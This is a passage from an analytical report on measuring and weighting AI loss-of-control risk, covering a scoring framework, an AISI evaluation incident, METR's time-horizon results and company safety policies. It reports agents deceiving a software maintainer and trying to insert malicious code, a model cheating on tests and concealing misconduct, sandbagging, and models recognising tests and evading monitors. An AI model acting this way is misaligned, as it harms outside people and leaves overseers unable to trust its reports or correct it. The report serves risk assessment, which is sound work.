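Rating properties separately does not show how they work together. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* proposes a theory of how three factors combine, and tries it out on 13 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. It divides the factors into 13 aspects. Misaligned motive has five, including power-seeking and a bias in favour of AI. Harm-enabling capability has three, namely autonomy, cyber skills and knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction. Monitoring evasion has five, including deception and sabotage.

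The 13 aspects are measured by 29 tasks, each scored from 0 to 1. The average of the tasks gives a score for each aspect, and the average of the aspects gives a score for each factor. Multiplying the three factor scores produces the loss-of-control score:

score = motive × capability × evasion

A model that scored 0.4 for motive, 0.6 for capability and 0.5 for evasion would have a total of 0.12, the product of the three. Multiplying fits the theory because a zero for any factor makes the total zero. The 13 models scored between 0.06 and 0.17. These totals are not probabilities of 6% and 17%, because the tasks measure things as different as correct answers about computer security and willingness to change an answer under pressure.

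To test whether the score predicts how models behave, the researchers built 20 simulated scenarios with 20 variations each, or 400 test cases. A model failed a case if it carried out the dangerous behaviour and a monitor did not notice. Across the 13 models, the correlation between the score and the average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. For individual models in individual scenarios, it was 0.57. The score therefore accounts for about 70% of the variation between models (0.84 squared), but only about a third of the variation between combinations of model and scenario (0.57 squared). It is much better at ranking models than at predicting what one model will do in a given scenario.

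Even the ranking is less certain than it looks, because the correlation of 0.84 is based on only 13 models. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.95, and that calculation treats the models as independent, although five belong to Alibaba's Qwen family.

The scenarios were also not an independent check on the theory, because the researchers built each one by combining one motive, one capability and one form of evasion from the same list they used for the score. In some examples, the instructions to the model encouraged the misbehaviour, so a failure may partly reflect obedience. The correlation is evidence that short tests can predict the results of longer ones, but it does not show whether either kind predicts a real loss of control. The researchers call for more realistic simulations.

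Another problem is that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 served as both the monitor and the judge of whether dangerous behaviour had occurred. The judge had more information than the monitor, including a list of suspicious actions to look for. Still, misbehaviour that GPT-4.1 tends to overlook in either role would count as safe. The failure rates also describe a model together with its monitor, so a stronger monitor would probably have lowered them.

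Some tasks also have doubtful construct validity. Curiosity counts towards misaligned motive, and one of its two tests records how often a model asks for clarification when a request is ambiguous. Asking would usually make a system easier to control, but here it raises the risk score. One bad task makes little difference to the overall score, which averages many tasks, but it matters more to a developer who uses the individual results to decide what to fix.

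The tests did help when used in that way. The researchers retrained one of the Qwen models on the three motives where it scored worst, and its failure rate fell from 32% to 25%. Retraining it on all five motives lowered the rate by the same amount but damaged its general abilities more. Without retraining, telling the monitor which forms of evasion the model was best at lowered the rate from 32% to 30%. The two measures together lowered it to 22%. A developer would learn from these results which remedy to apply first, without estimating the chance of a catastrophe. But 22% is still high, and the researchers measured the improvement on the same simulated cases as before.

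### Ten runs out of 122

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a routine evaluation in which AI agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of those runs agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and to deceive a human maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

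Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%. The runs were not independent trials and did not all have the same chance of misbehaviour, so the 95% confidence interval that assumes both, roughly 4.5% to 14.4%, does not apply.

The chance clearly differed between models. Nine of the 10 runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, which AISI had tested 43 times, so its rate was 21%, with an interval of about 11% to 35%. The other run involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been tested 35 times, so its rate was about 3%. The other five models had no such incidents in 44 runs, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%. The overall 8.2% therefore depends on how often AISI used each model. If it had used Mythos 5 every time, about 25 of the 122 runs would probably have gone wrong.

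The runs weren't fully independent either. One agent left accounts and materials that later agents found and used, and AISI traces the 19 actions mainly to a single sustained line of activity. Incidents that share a cause provide less information than the same number of independent ones. If the 122 runs provided only as much information as 61 independent runs, for example, the interval would widen to about 3.6% to 17.8%.

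Even a precise rate would not transfer to ordinary use. AISI gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour, to find out the most the models could do. The public cannot use the models in this configuration. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the rules, and AISI had not explicitly told the agents to leave outsiders alone.

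These conditions probably raised the rate, but nobody varied them one at a time to measure by how much. The faulty prompts can't fully explain the misbehaviour, since it also occurred in some runs with correct instructions. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings, so nobody knows how far to scale down the 8.2%.

Even a low rate per run could produce many incidents, because ordinary use involves far more runs. If the rate were a thousand times lower, at 0.0082%, ten million runs would still produce about 820 incidents. Estimating the total would require both the rate under ordinary conditions and the number of times people use agents in comparable ways.

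The evaluation is much stronger evidence that the behaviour is possible, because one well-documented case is enough to show that. Scientific American reports that AISI considered the Mythos 5 episode its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. The episode would be a deviation on the scale of Stix and colleagues, since people contained it and found no lasting damage. It does not show that the same agent could cause a bounded or strict loss of control.

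The incident also gave some information about oversight. The unsanctioned activity took place between 25 and 28 July. AISI's general security monitoring raised an alarm on 28 July, and staff ended all the runs within an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, but is now adding it, along with finer control over internet access.

Those changes bring back the limit on realism that Uuk and colleagues described. This evaluation was unusually realistic because the agents could reach real people, who had not agreed to take part. AISI hopes to keep its tests realistic under tighter controls, but restricting agents' access to the outside world will also limit what the tests can show about how they would act there.

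### Models that recognise a test

AISI could not determine when the agents understood that their actions were real. An agent that knew this and carried on would be more worrying than one that believed everything was part of an exercise, because the second agent might behave better when it knew that people could get hurt.

Anthropic has investigated four other incidents in which evaluators told its Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, although a misconfiguration had left them connected to the open internet. A model that wrongly believes it is in a test can therefore cause real harm, but its misbehaviour under that belief may overstate how often it would misbehave if it knew its actions had real effects.

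A safety test can also make a model look safer than it is, because a model that recognises the test may behave better than it would in normal use. Evaluators who don't know what a model believes can't tell whether the rate they measure is too high or too low.

Evidence on whether models can recognise tests appears to conflict. Situational awareness received a "weakly implausible" rating in the review by Uuk and colleagues, which would suggest that the problem is limited. But the 13 models in the behavioural framework averaged 0.71 on situational awareness, and METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, observed a substantial degree of it in GPT-5.6 Sol.

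This is probably partly because some of these models are newer. The tests also differ. Some of the negative studies in the review tested whether models have reliable knowledge of their own internal states. The framework tested whether a model could find a monitoring program among other files, or work out from data and logs whether it was in training, testing or use. A model needs only the second kind of awareness to behave differently when tested, so evaluators would be unwise to rely on the older negative results.

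A model that recognises a test may not exploit it. The framework measures sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, by asking models the same questions about hazardous topics under two prompts, one describing a monitored evaluation before release and the other unmonitored use. A model that did worse under the first prompt was presumably hiding what it knew. The average sandbagging score across this and a second, similar test was only 0.18. This is mildly reassuring, but the comparison works only if models believe the second prompt. A model that took both situations for tests would answer similarly in each and score close to zero, whatever it might do in real use.

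### One model, three time horizons

Measurement can be difficult even when everyone agrees on what a model did. METR measures a model's ability by its *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Cheating means exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended.

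| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. When a model cheats, the evaluator doesn't find out whether the model could have solved the task honestly, so scoring the attempt as either a failure or a success means assuming the answer. Leaving the attempt out avoids that assumption but removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the middle interval is so wide. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

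Counting cheating as failure makes sense for an employer who wants to know how much honest work a model can do. For loss of control, though, this would treat one of the most relevant findings as a lack of ability. A model that finds and exploits a flaw in its test has shown skill and a willingness to break rules. Reporting the cheating rate beside the time horizon would be more informative than choosing one scoring rule that hides the behaviour. However, METR thinks that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can influence the cheating rate.

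METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading models. It relied on other benchmark results that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a reasonable way to judge a model when the main measurement fails, but it is harder for outsiders to check. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

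GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misconduct fairly openly, and OpenAI detected incidents during internal use and told METR about them. This gives METR some reassurance that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. METR would worry more if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

One objection to this reasoning is that no test result could count as good news, because visible misbehaviour is a warning and its absence is a worse one. The objection is right about simple counts of incidents. Suppose that a model misbehaves 100 times and its developer detects 80 cases. If only 20 cases are detected with the next model, the developer can't tell from the count whether that model misbehaved less (25 times, with 80% still detected) or hid its misbehaviour better (100 times, with only 20% detected).

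Testing the monitoring with planted flaws, as in the coding agent example, could help show whether a fall in incidents reflects real improvement. If the monitoring still catches 80% of the planted flaws, the fall from 80 incidents to 20 is evidence of real improvement, as long as the model's own misconduct is no harder to spot. According to METR, a traditional evaluation before release cannot establish whether a model has merely become better at evading the monitoring, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

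## Why give a risk less weight in assessment because it cannot be quantified?

Even direct tests of AI models leave a lot unknown about loss of control, so a company or regulator with limited staff may prefer to work on risks it understands better. There is a serious case for this preference, and several AI developers have written something like it into their safety policies. But giving the risk "less weight" could mean spending less time on it, giving it a lower score, or leaving it off the list of risks that trigger safeguards.

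### The case for less weight

Assessment takes time. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, staff test for every tracked category at each release the policy covers. Each extra category adds work to all of those releases, and OpenAI was already releasing models more often than before. The work is worthwhile when a result can change a decision. For example, if testers find that a model can help a novice make a known biological weapon, the company has to add safeguards before release. Testers achieve much less in the same time if nobody can say what a bad result would look like.

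A risk that nobody can measure is also hard to rank or check. In draft guidance in 2020, the White House budget office asked American agencies to look for harms whose expected costs exceed their expected benefits, and an agency can't make that comparison without a probability. If a developer promises stronger safeguards once its model becomes "difficult to control", critics can claim that this has happened, the developer can deny it, and neither can prove the other wrong. With a test and a pass mark agreed in advance, both can look at the result.

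Making up a number would not help. The bowtie model's 12.8% rested largely on guesses, but a reader who saw only the result could easily mistake it for a measurement. *AI's Risky Business* (Budish, 2021) warns about this false certainty and traces the demand for numbers to programmers, who need rules they can express in code, and to policymakers who want clear lines that programmers and judges can apply.

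Another reason is the concern behind *Humanity in the Age of AI* that speculative dangers draw attention away from harms people can already observe. Anyone can describe a catastrophe that no test could rule out. If a regulator gave all of these full weight, its priorities would be set by the people who imagined the most catastrophes. Asking for measurable evidence gives the regulator a principled way to give such dangers less weight.

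These are good reasons not to invent a number, but it doesn't follow that the risk should rank low. Budish accepts the point about false certainty but concludes that governments should assess AI risks qualitatively, through discussion among the people affected. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, as he describes it, shows how risks can be ranked without probabilities. To decide whether a new kind of system was as risky as those already on the list, the Commission would consider whether it had already caused harm or serious concern, how many people it could affect, and whether they could reverse the outcome. Rankings like this are harder for outsiders to check than test scores, and Budish concedes that his approach is imprecise and unpredictable.

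He also argues that the choice between numbers and judgement determines which harms and which experts count. Uuk and colleagues pointed out that harms with simple causes are easier to document, and researchers can only measure what somebody pays them to study. A rule that admits only measured risks would therefore not be a neutral filter, because it would favour risks that have already received attention.

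### Effort, scores and thresholds

The developer of the coding agent that might hide changes from its reviewers could put one tester on the problem instead of five, which reduces *effort*. It could investigate thoroughly but give the risk a low *score*, so that other risks come first. Or it could set no capability *threshold* for hiding changes, in which case no test result would oblige it to strengthen its safeguards.

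A developer can do one of these without the others. For example, it might assign more researchers to a risk because it understands the risk poorly, but set no threshold until they have produced a usable test.

Giving a risk less weight can mean spending fewer hours on it, giving it a lower score, or setting no threshold for it, and the arguments for less weight don't support all three equally. A shortage of staff is a reason to spend fewer hours on a risk, but it doesn't justify a lower score, because the danger is the same size however many people study it. The need for outside checks is a reason not to set a threshold that nobody can test. The worry about invented numbers is a reason to give no score rather than a low one, since a low score without evidence is also invented.

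### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria.

| Criterion | What OpenAI means by it |
|---|---|
| Plausible | It is possible to identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm |
| Measurable | OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for the harm |
| Severe | Death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
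| Net new | Nobody could cause the harm in this form, or at this scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021 |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People suffer the harm at once, or have no feasible way to remedy it |

OpenAI wrote in its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), that it wanted a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. Three categories met the new framework's criteria, which draw partly on an earlier framework from Meta. They are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research.

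OpenAI previously tracked "model autonomy" as a single category. It kept tracking self-improvement, partly because very fast progress could overwhelm human oversight, and moved the rest to a new list of "research categories". One of these is long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. Another is autonomous replication and adaptation, in which a model survives, copies itself, resists shutdown and acquires resources. The list also includes sandbagging, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological capabilities.

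OpenAI moved long-range autonomy and replication to its research list because its threat models, the accounts of how these capabilities would lead to harm, were not yet mature enough. It thought both might qualify to move back later. More generally, OpenAI puts a capability on this list if the capability needs more work before anyone can measure it rigorously, or if it does no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against other risks.

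For the research categories, OpenAI promises to develop threat models and tests, publish summaries where feasible and review the findings periodically. It does not promise to test for these risks at each covered release or to strengthen safeguards when a model reaches a set level of ability. So OpenAI gives these risks less weight in its thresholds, while promising to study them more. It hasn't scored them lower, since it publishes no risk scores.

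The criterion of measurability doesn't require a probability of harm. OpenAI tracks biological weapons without publishing the chance of an attack, because it can test whether a model gives a novice useful help. OpenAI's policy is therefore not a precedent for giving loss of control less weight on the grounds that its probability is unknown. A good test of replication, with a convincing account of the harm replication could cause, would meet the criterion even if nobody could say how likely a catastrophe was.

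A filter of this kind has particular trouble with behaviour that interferes with measurement. A model that deliberately underperforms makes every other capability test less reliable, and this behaviour is hard to test for because the model hides what the test is looking for. OpenAI partly recognises this, and its possible responses to sandbagging include assuming a conservative upper bound for the model's true ability, so that uncertainty leads to more caution. For long-range autonomy, one possible response is a report on safeguards against misalignment if the model reaches a threshold in a tracked category. But among the tracked categories, only the "High" cybersecurity threshold specifically requires safeguards against a misaligned model, and only for large-scale internal use. Some of the protection against losing control therefore depends on tests for other risks.

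The nuclear category shows how two different reasons for giving a risk less weight can get mixed together. OpenAI says that it can't fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, which limits its information but gives no reason to think the danger is small. OpenAI also points out that fissile material is very hard to get. Only this second reason could justify a lower score, because it makes the harm less likely.

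### Objections to the criteria

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects to a policy that covers only dangers OpenAI can name and measure. He thinks that defending only "against moves I can lay out in detail" is bound to fail, especially with autonomy and replication. He also disputes that these risks were too immature to track in April 2025. He argues that autonomy was improving quickly and that a new benchmark, RepliBench, suggested models were already close to replicating themselves.

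OpenAI's position has some support, since Uuk and colleagues later rated the evidence on replication as only "speculative". But a preparedness framework is supposed to deal with dangers before the evidence is complete, and Mowshowitz worries that OpenAI will put off dealing with a risk until it is too late. Whether OpenAI would act too late depends on how much time would pass between a convincing test result and serious harm. It could move replication to the tracked list and prepare if it had a year, but probably not if it had only a few weeks.

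The first version of the policy, a beta that OpenAI (2023) published in December 2023, also provided for "unknown unknowns", dangers that nobody had yet identified. The 2025 version has no such category, and OpenAI plans to revise the policy when it learns of a new risk. Mowshowitz replies that the old category was meant to prepare for dangers without having to identify them first. It is hard to see what threshold could apply to an unidentified danger, but that doesn't justify dropping the search for such dangers, because a company can still pay people to look for them.

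OpenAI also removed persuasion. It said that the risk did not fit its criteria and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. Mowshowitz suspects the reason was the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He accepts that a company can reasonably leave out harms that people can repair, but people who have been talked into something may not want to repair the harm.

Passive loss of control raises the same difficulty. If people hand over one decision after another to AI systems, no step is sudden and each looks reversible, so the harm may become impossible to remedy only when the process is nearly complete. This risk could fall outside OpenAI's thresholds even if someone found a good way to measure it.

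Insisting on a clear measurement can also delay a warning. One of OpenAI's signs of "Critical" self-improvement is that a model produces an advance as large as the one from o1 to o3 in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (four weeks, for example) and keeps up that pace for several months. If "several" means three, the company would be about three generations further on before it could confirm that it had crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz thinks at least four is more likely, since each new model would speed up work on the next. He had heard that this sign was only a backstop for another, the arrival of a superhuman research agent, which should come sooner but is more open to argument.

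A more favourable post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, says the 2025 version is clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together and praises its attention to misaligned models used within OpenAI. But the post argues that the proposed safeguards are inadequate and that OpenAI doesn't say how confident it must be that they work, so the policy commits the company to very little.

### The promised rewrite

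On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the policy because it no longer suited the systems the company was building. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that outside organisations would take part. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the existing policy to classify the company's model Astra as "Critical" in cybersecurity. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's use of isolated test environments, alignment tests and monitoring. OpenAI does not appear to have published a rewritten policy by the end of that month, so it is unclear whether the company will still require a risk to be measurable before tracking it.

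In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, company leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI proposes that developers across the industry be required to show adequate safeguards before passing successive thresholds. It would base the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, and other tests. The criteria for passing the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the model.

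This proposal still depends heavily on measurement, but it measures perplexity, which reflects general ability rather than one named danger. A perplexity threshold could therefore trigger safeguards before anyone had worked out exactly how people might lose control of AI. But nobody knows which level of perplexity is dangerous, and two models with the same score could differ greatly in how often they deceive people.

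OpenAI addresses loss of control both in its policy on severe risks and in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which deals with its duties under EU rules.

### Exclusions at other companies

Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, made the most direct argument for exclusion. It left autonomy and self-replication out of its framework, along with radiological and nuclear risks. Its stated reason, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, was that studies of how likely these capabilities are to arise and cause real harm use immature methods and often lack a clear threat model.

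Cohere at least gives a reason that others can examine, which is that the studies are weak. But weak studies are compatible with either a high or a low risk, so their weakness is a reason to fund better ones. Evidence that Cohere's own models can't replicate or act for long without supervision would have been a better reason to give the risk less weight, because it would bear on how large the risk is.

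Other companies include loss of control in their frameworks but set fewer requirements for it. Google DeepMind has thresholds for misalignment but describes them as exploratory and sets no criteria for acceptable risk. Elon Musk's xAI sets a limit for misuse, at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, but sets none for loss of control.

These comparisons come from an audit by SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. Its researchers scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores range from 0% for a criterion the company never mentions to 100% for one it meets to the highest standard. The audit's four parts count equally.

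| Company | Governance | Mitigation | Analysis and evaluation | Identifying risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
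| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% | 18% |

SaferAI chose a demanding benchmark. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so the low totals don't by themselves show that companies are careless. The researchers scored only what the frameworks promise, which makes scores too low for companies that take unpublished precautions and too high for those that break their promises. The researchers had also helped to write G42's framework, and they assessed Anthropic's policy before the company rewrote it in February 2026.

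Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% on justifying the risks they exclude. SaferAI credits OpenAI and Meta with publishing criteria for including risks, but finds that neither explains why the excluded categories fail those criteria. This is slightly harsh on OpenAI, which gives reasons for moving autonomy and nuclear risks, although it doesn't say which of the five criteria each one fails. No company scored above 10% on looking for kinds of risk not yet identified. Leaving out a risk for lack of evidence is easier to defend if somebody is looking for the evidence, but these companies hardly promise in writing to do so.

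Measures against loss of control were the weakest part of mitigation. The median score was 6%, the highest was OpenAI's 30%, and nine of the 12 companies scored 10% or less. SaferAI found that companies typically described research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they would apply. The best score for protecting models against theft was 74%. The audit can't show that poor measurement caused this gap, because techniques for controlling a misaligned model are also much less developed than ordinary computer security. But a company that sets no threshold for a risk has no deadline for having safeguards ready.

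SaferAI also found that no company publishes probabilities for the risk scenarios it has identified, and none sets a limit on acceptable risk that combines probability and severity. OpenAI, for example, says how many deaths would count as severe harm but not what chance of those deaths it would tolerate. If lacking a probability were enough reason to give a risk less weight, the companies would also have to give less weight to biological weapons and cyberattacks, which they track but haven't quantified.

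### Multiplying by confidence

A company that scores its risks might adjust each score for the quality of the evidence. Suppose it rates severity and likelihood from 0 to 10 and multiplies them. Risk A, a severe loss of control, gets 10 for severity and 3 for likelihood, for a score of 30. Risk B, a well-studied kind of cybercrime, gets 6 and 4, for a score of 24. The company then multiplies each score by its confidence in the estimate, 0.2 for A and 0.9 for B. A falls to 6 and B to 21.6, so B now ranks above A.

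This can be correct if "confidence" means the probability that the danger exists. For example, A might be possible only if a model can copy itself to other machines. If the company thinks there is a 20% chance that its model can, and the likelihood of 3 assumes that it can, the overall likelihood is 0.2 × 3, or 0.6, and a score of 6 is right. But if the analysts had already lowered the likelihood to 3 because they doubted that the model could copy itself, multiplying by 0.2 would count the same doubt twice.

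More often, low confidence means that the studies are few or poor. The true likelihood could then be above 3 as easily as below it, and a multiplier that can only lower the score treats ignorance as improbability. A better method gives the estimate partial weight and fills in the rest with a baseline, the likelihood one would assume for a risk of this kind without any studies:

adjusted likelihood = confidence × estimate + (1 − confidence) × baseline

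With a baseline of 2.5, A's likelihood becomes 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 2.5, or 2.6, and its score is 26. B's likelihood becomes 3.85 and its score 23.1, so A stays ahead. With a baseline of 1, A's score drops to 14 and B's to 22.2, and the order reverses. The scores are equal at a baseline of about 2.1. Multiplying by confidence alone is the same as setting the baseline to zero, which assumes that a risk nobody has studied can't happen.

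A sceptic can defend a low baseline by arguing that most disasters people imagine never occur. This is probably the best argument for a lower score, and it may well be right about many speculative risks. But it is a claim about how often such disasters happen, so the sceptic needs evidence for it, which the absence of a measurement doesn't provide.

The same figures lead to a different conclusion when the company decides what to study next. If A's likelihood could be anywhere from 1 to 8, its score could be anywhere from 10 to 80. If B's likelihood is between 3.5 and 4.5, its score is between 21 and 27. More research on A could settle which risk should come first, while more research on B would hardly affect the order. Low confidence is then a reason to put more effort into assessment, if an available study could narrow the range. If the only informative test of A would be too dangerous to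 run, the testers may be more useful working on B.

The result also depends on what a point of severity means. If each extra point stands for ten times as much damage, A is 10,000 times as severe as B, and still almost 1,700 times as important after adjusting for likelihood and confidence. Those who favor giving unquantified risks less weight could reasonably object that any imagined extinction could then outrank every documented harm, however thin the evidence. But a confidence multiplier of 0.2 would not prevent this. The company would have to decide openly how much to let very severe but poorly understood outcomes dominate its ranking.

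According to SaferAI, NVIDIA already uses a formula that multiplies likelihood, severity and "observability". The effect of a third factor depends on which way its scale runs. Engineers who use failure mode and effects analysis, a long-established method for finding weaknesses in a design, also multiply three ratings, but they give a fault a *higher* rating when it is hard to detect, because it is more likely to reach the user unnoticed. Applied to the coding agent, this method would move a hidden flaw up the list because it is hard to detect, whereas a confidence multiplier would move it down for the same reason.

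## Does the lack of a probability excuse skipping mitigation?

A company that ranks loss of control low in its assessment still has to decide whether to isolate its coding agent, limit what the agent may do and prepare for an emergency. The argument against putting these decisions off until somebody produces a usable probability is that a company can have good reason to take precautions against a danger it can't quantify. People have made much the same argument about pesticides, nuclear power and climate change. It is strong for cheap safeguards but much weaker for expensive ones.

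### The counterargument, premise by premise

Not knowing a probability is different from knowing that it is low, and even people who doubt the danger can accept this. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative AI risk they discuss. By "speculative" they mean that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero, although research might settle the matter. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then resolved the uncertainty. Before then, astronomers had no grounds for treating the risk as zero.

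A clean safety record can also mislead. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) note in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the space shuttle *Challenger* launched successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and that this record contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings.

However, not knowing a risk's probability is not enough reason to act. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* points out that governments don't worry much about an alien invasion. Anyone who wants a safeguard has to give some reason to take the danger seriously, even if it is only limited laboratory evidence of the kind that Uuk and colleagues reviewed.

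The next premise is that some losses are permanent. Waiting for better evidence makes sense when people can correct a mistake later. Uuk and colleagues argue that researchers may be able to improve the evidence, but a loss of control may be impossible to reverse. They add that in the most severe scenarios, people might be unable to detect an incident after a model's release or trace it to its cause. Stix and colleagues say loss of control could be a "creeping problem", in which it is hard to tell when people lost control.

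Irreversibility matters most for strict loss. A company whose agent deletes a database can often restore a backup and tighten its rules afterwards. But safeguards can also cause permanent harm through delay. If one slowed medical research, some patients might die before a treatment arrived. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to act early only if the safeguard doesn't cause comparable harm.

The last premise is that some safeguards cost little or are useful anyway. Giving an agent access only to the files it needs also limits the damage from ordinary software faults and stolen passwords. Uuk and colleagues note that tests of persuasion and autonomous replication also help assess deliberate misuse, so they are worth funding even if loss of control never happens.

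Together, these premises support taking some precautions before anyone has estimated the risk, but they don't establish how much a developer should be willing to spend on those precautions.

### A break-even probability

Suppose a developer is considering tighter limits on all its agents for the next ten years. Let C be the cost of the limits, L the loss if the agents escape control, and p the unknown probability that they escape without the limits. Let e be the fraction of the risk that the limits remove.

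Without the limits, the expected loss is p × L. With them, the developer pays C and still faces an expected loss of p × (1 − e) × L. The limits therefore prevent an expected loss of p × e × L, and they are worth their cost if this is greater than C. The two amounts are equal at the *break-even probability*:

p* = C / (e × L)

If the limits cost $0.2 billion, remove a fifth of the risk and guard against a loss of $100 billion, p* is 0.2 / (0.2 × 100), or 1%. For a loss of $10 trillion, it falls to 0.01%. The developer only needs to judge whether the true probability is above or below p*. In both examples, the limits are worth their cost whether that probability is 2% or 20%.

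| Measure | Cost | Fraction of risk removed | Loss | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on agents | $0.2 billion | 0.2 | $100 billion | 1% |
| The same limits, global disaster | $0.2 billion | 0.2 | $10 trillion | 0.01% |
| The same limits, counting only the developer's own loss | $0.2 billion | 0.2 | $10 billion | 10% |
| A long pause in development | $45 billion | 0.9 | $100 billion | 50% |

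These amounts are illustrative, but they show how much the conclusion depends on the mitigation being considered. If a disaster would cause a loss of $100 billion, a pause that cost $45 billion and removed nine-tenths of the risk would be justified only if the chance of disaster were at least 50%. For a loss of that size, someone who thinks the chance is probably between 2% and 20% should adopt the limits and reject the pause.

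The table also shows why governments can't leave the decision to developers. If a developer would bear only $10 billion of a $100 billion loss, its break-even probability is 10%, while society's is 1%. At a probability of 5%, the developer would expect to save money by skipping a safeguard that is worth its cost to society.

Deciding whether a risk is above or below p* still takes a judgement about probability, though a much less demanding one. Of the groups on the LEAP panel, the public gave the lowest median probability, 35%, for an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or costs $100 billion by 2050. That figure also covers misuse and smaller disasters, but someone who accepts it and puts the probability of a $100 billion loss of control below 1% over the same period must believe that such an event accounts for less than about a thirty-fifth of the risk, which could be true but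 needs an argument.

The answer is less clear for someone who distrusts all such forecasts. The 2022 tournament's median estimates of the chance of extinction through AI were 0.38% and 3%. Both are far above the 0.01% threshold, but only the second is above the 1% threshold. The public's estimate of 1 in 30 million is below both thresholds. A break-even probability is most helpful when it is well outside the range of estimates that people take seriously.

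### Choosing the smaller regret

Decision theorists also have rules that don't use probabilities. One is *minimax regret*. For each possible outcome, the developer compares the result of each option with the best result it could have had. The difference is that option's regret. The developer then picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

In the $100 billion case, assume for simplicity that the limits would reduce the damage by a fifth. If the harm came, a developer that had skipped them would have saved $0.2 billion but suffered $20 billion of avoidable damage, so its regret would be $19.8 billion. If it had adopted them and no harm came, its regret would be only the $0.2 billion it had spent.

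| Choice | Regret if the harm comes | Regret if it does not | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the limits | $19.8 billion | $0 | $19.8 billion |
| Adopt the limits | $0 | $0.2 billion | $0.2 billion |

The rule clearly favours adopting the limits, but it would still do so if they cost $9.9 billion, because the possible regret would be $10.1 billion from skipping them and $9.9 billion from adopting them. With only two outcomes, minimax regret always leads to the same choice as assuming a 50% chance of harm. That is far too high for most imagined disasters, so the rule can't establish by itself that a safeguard is worthwhile. Adopting the limits is reasonable in the original example because they are so cheap that even a 1% risk would justify them.

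### The precautionary principle

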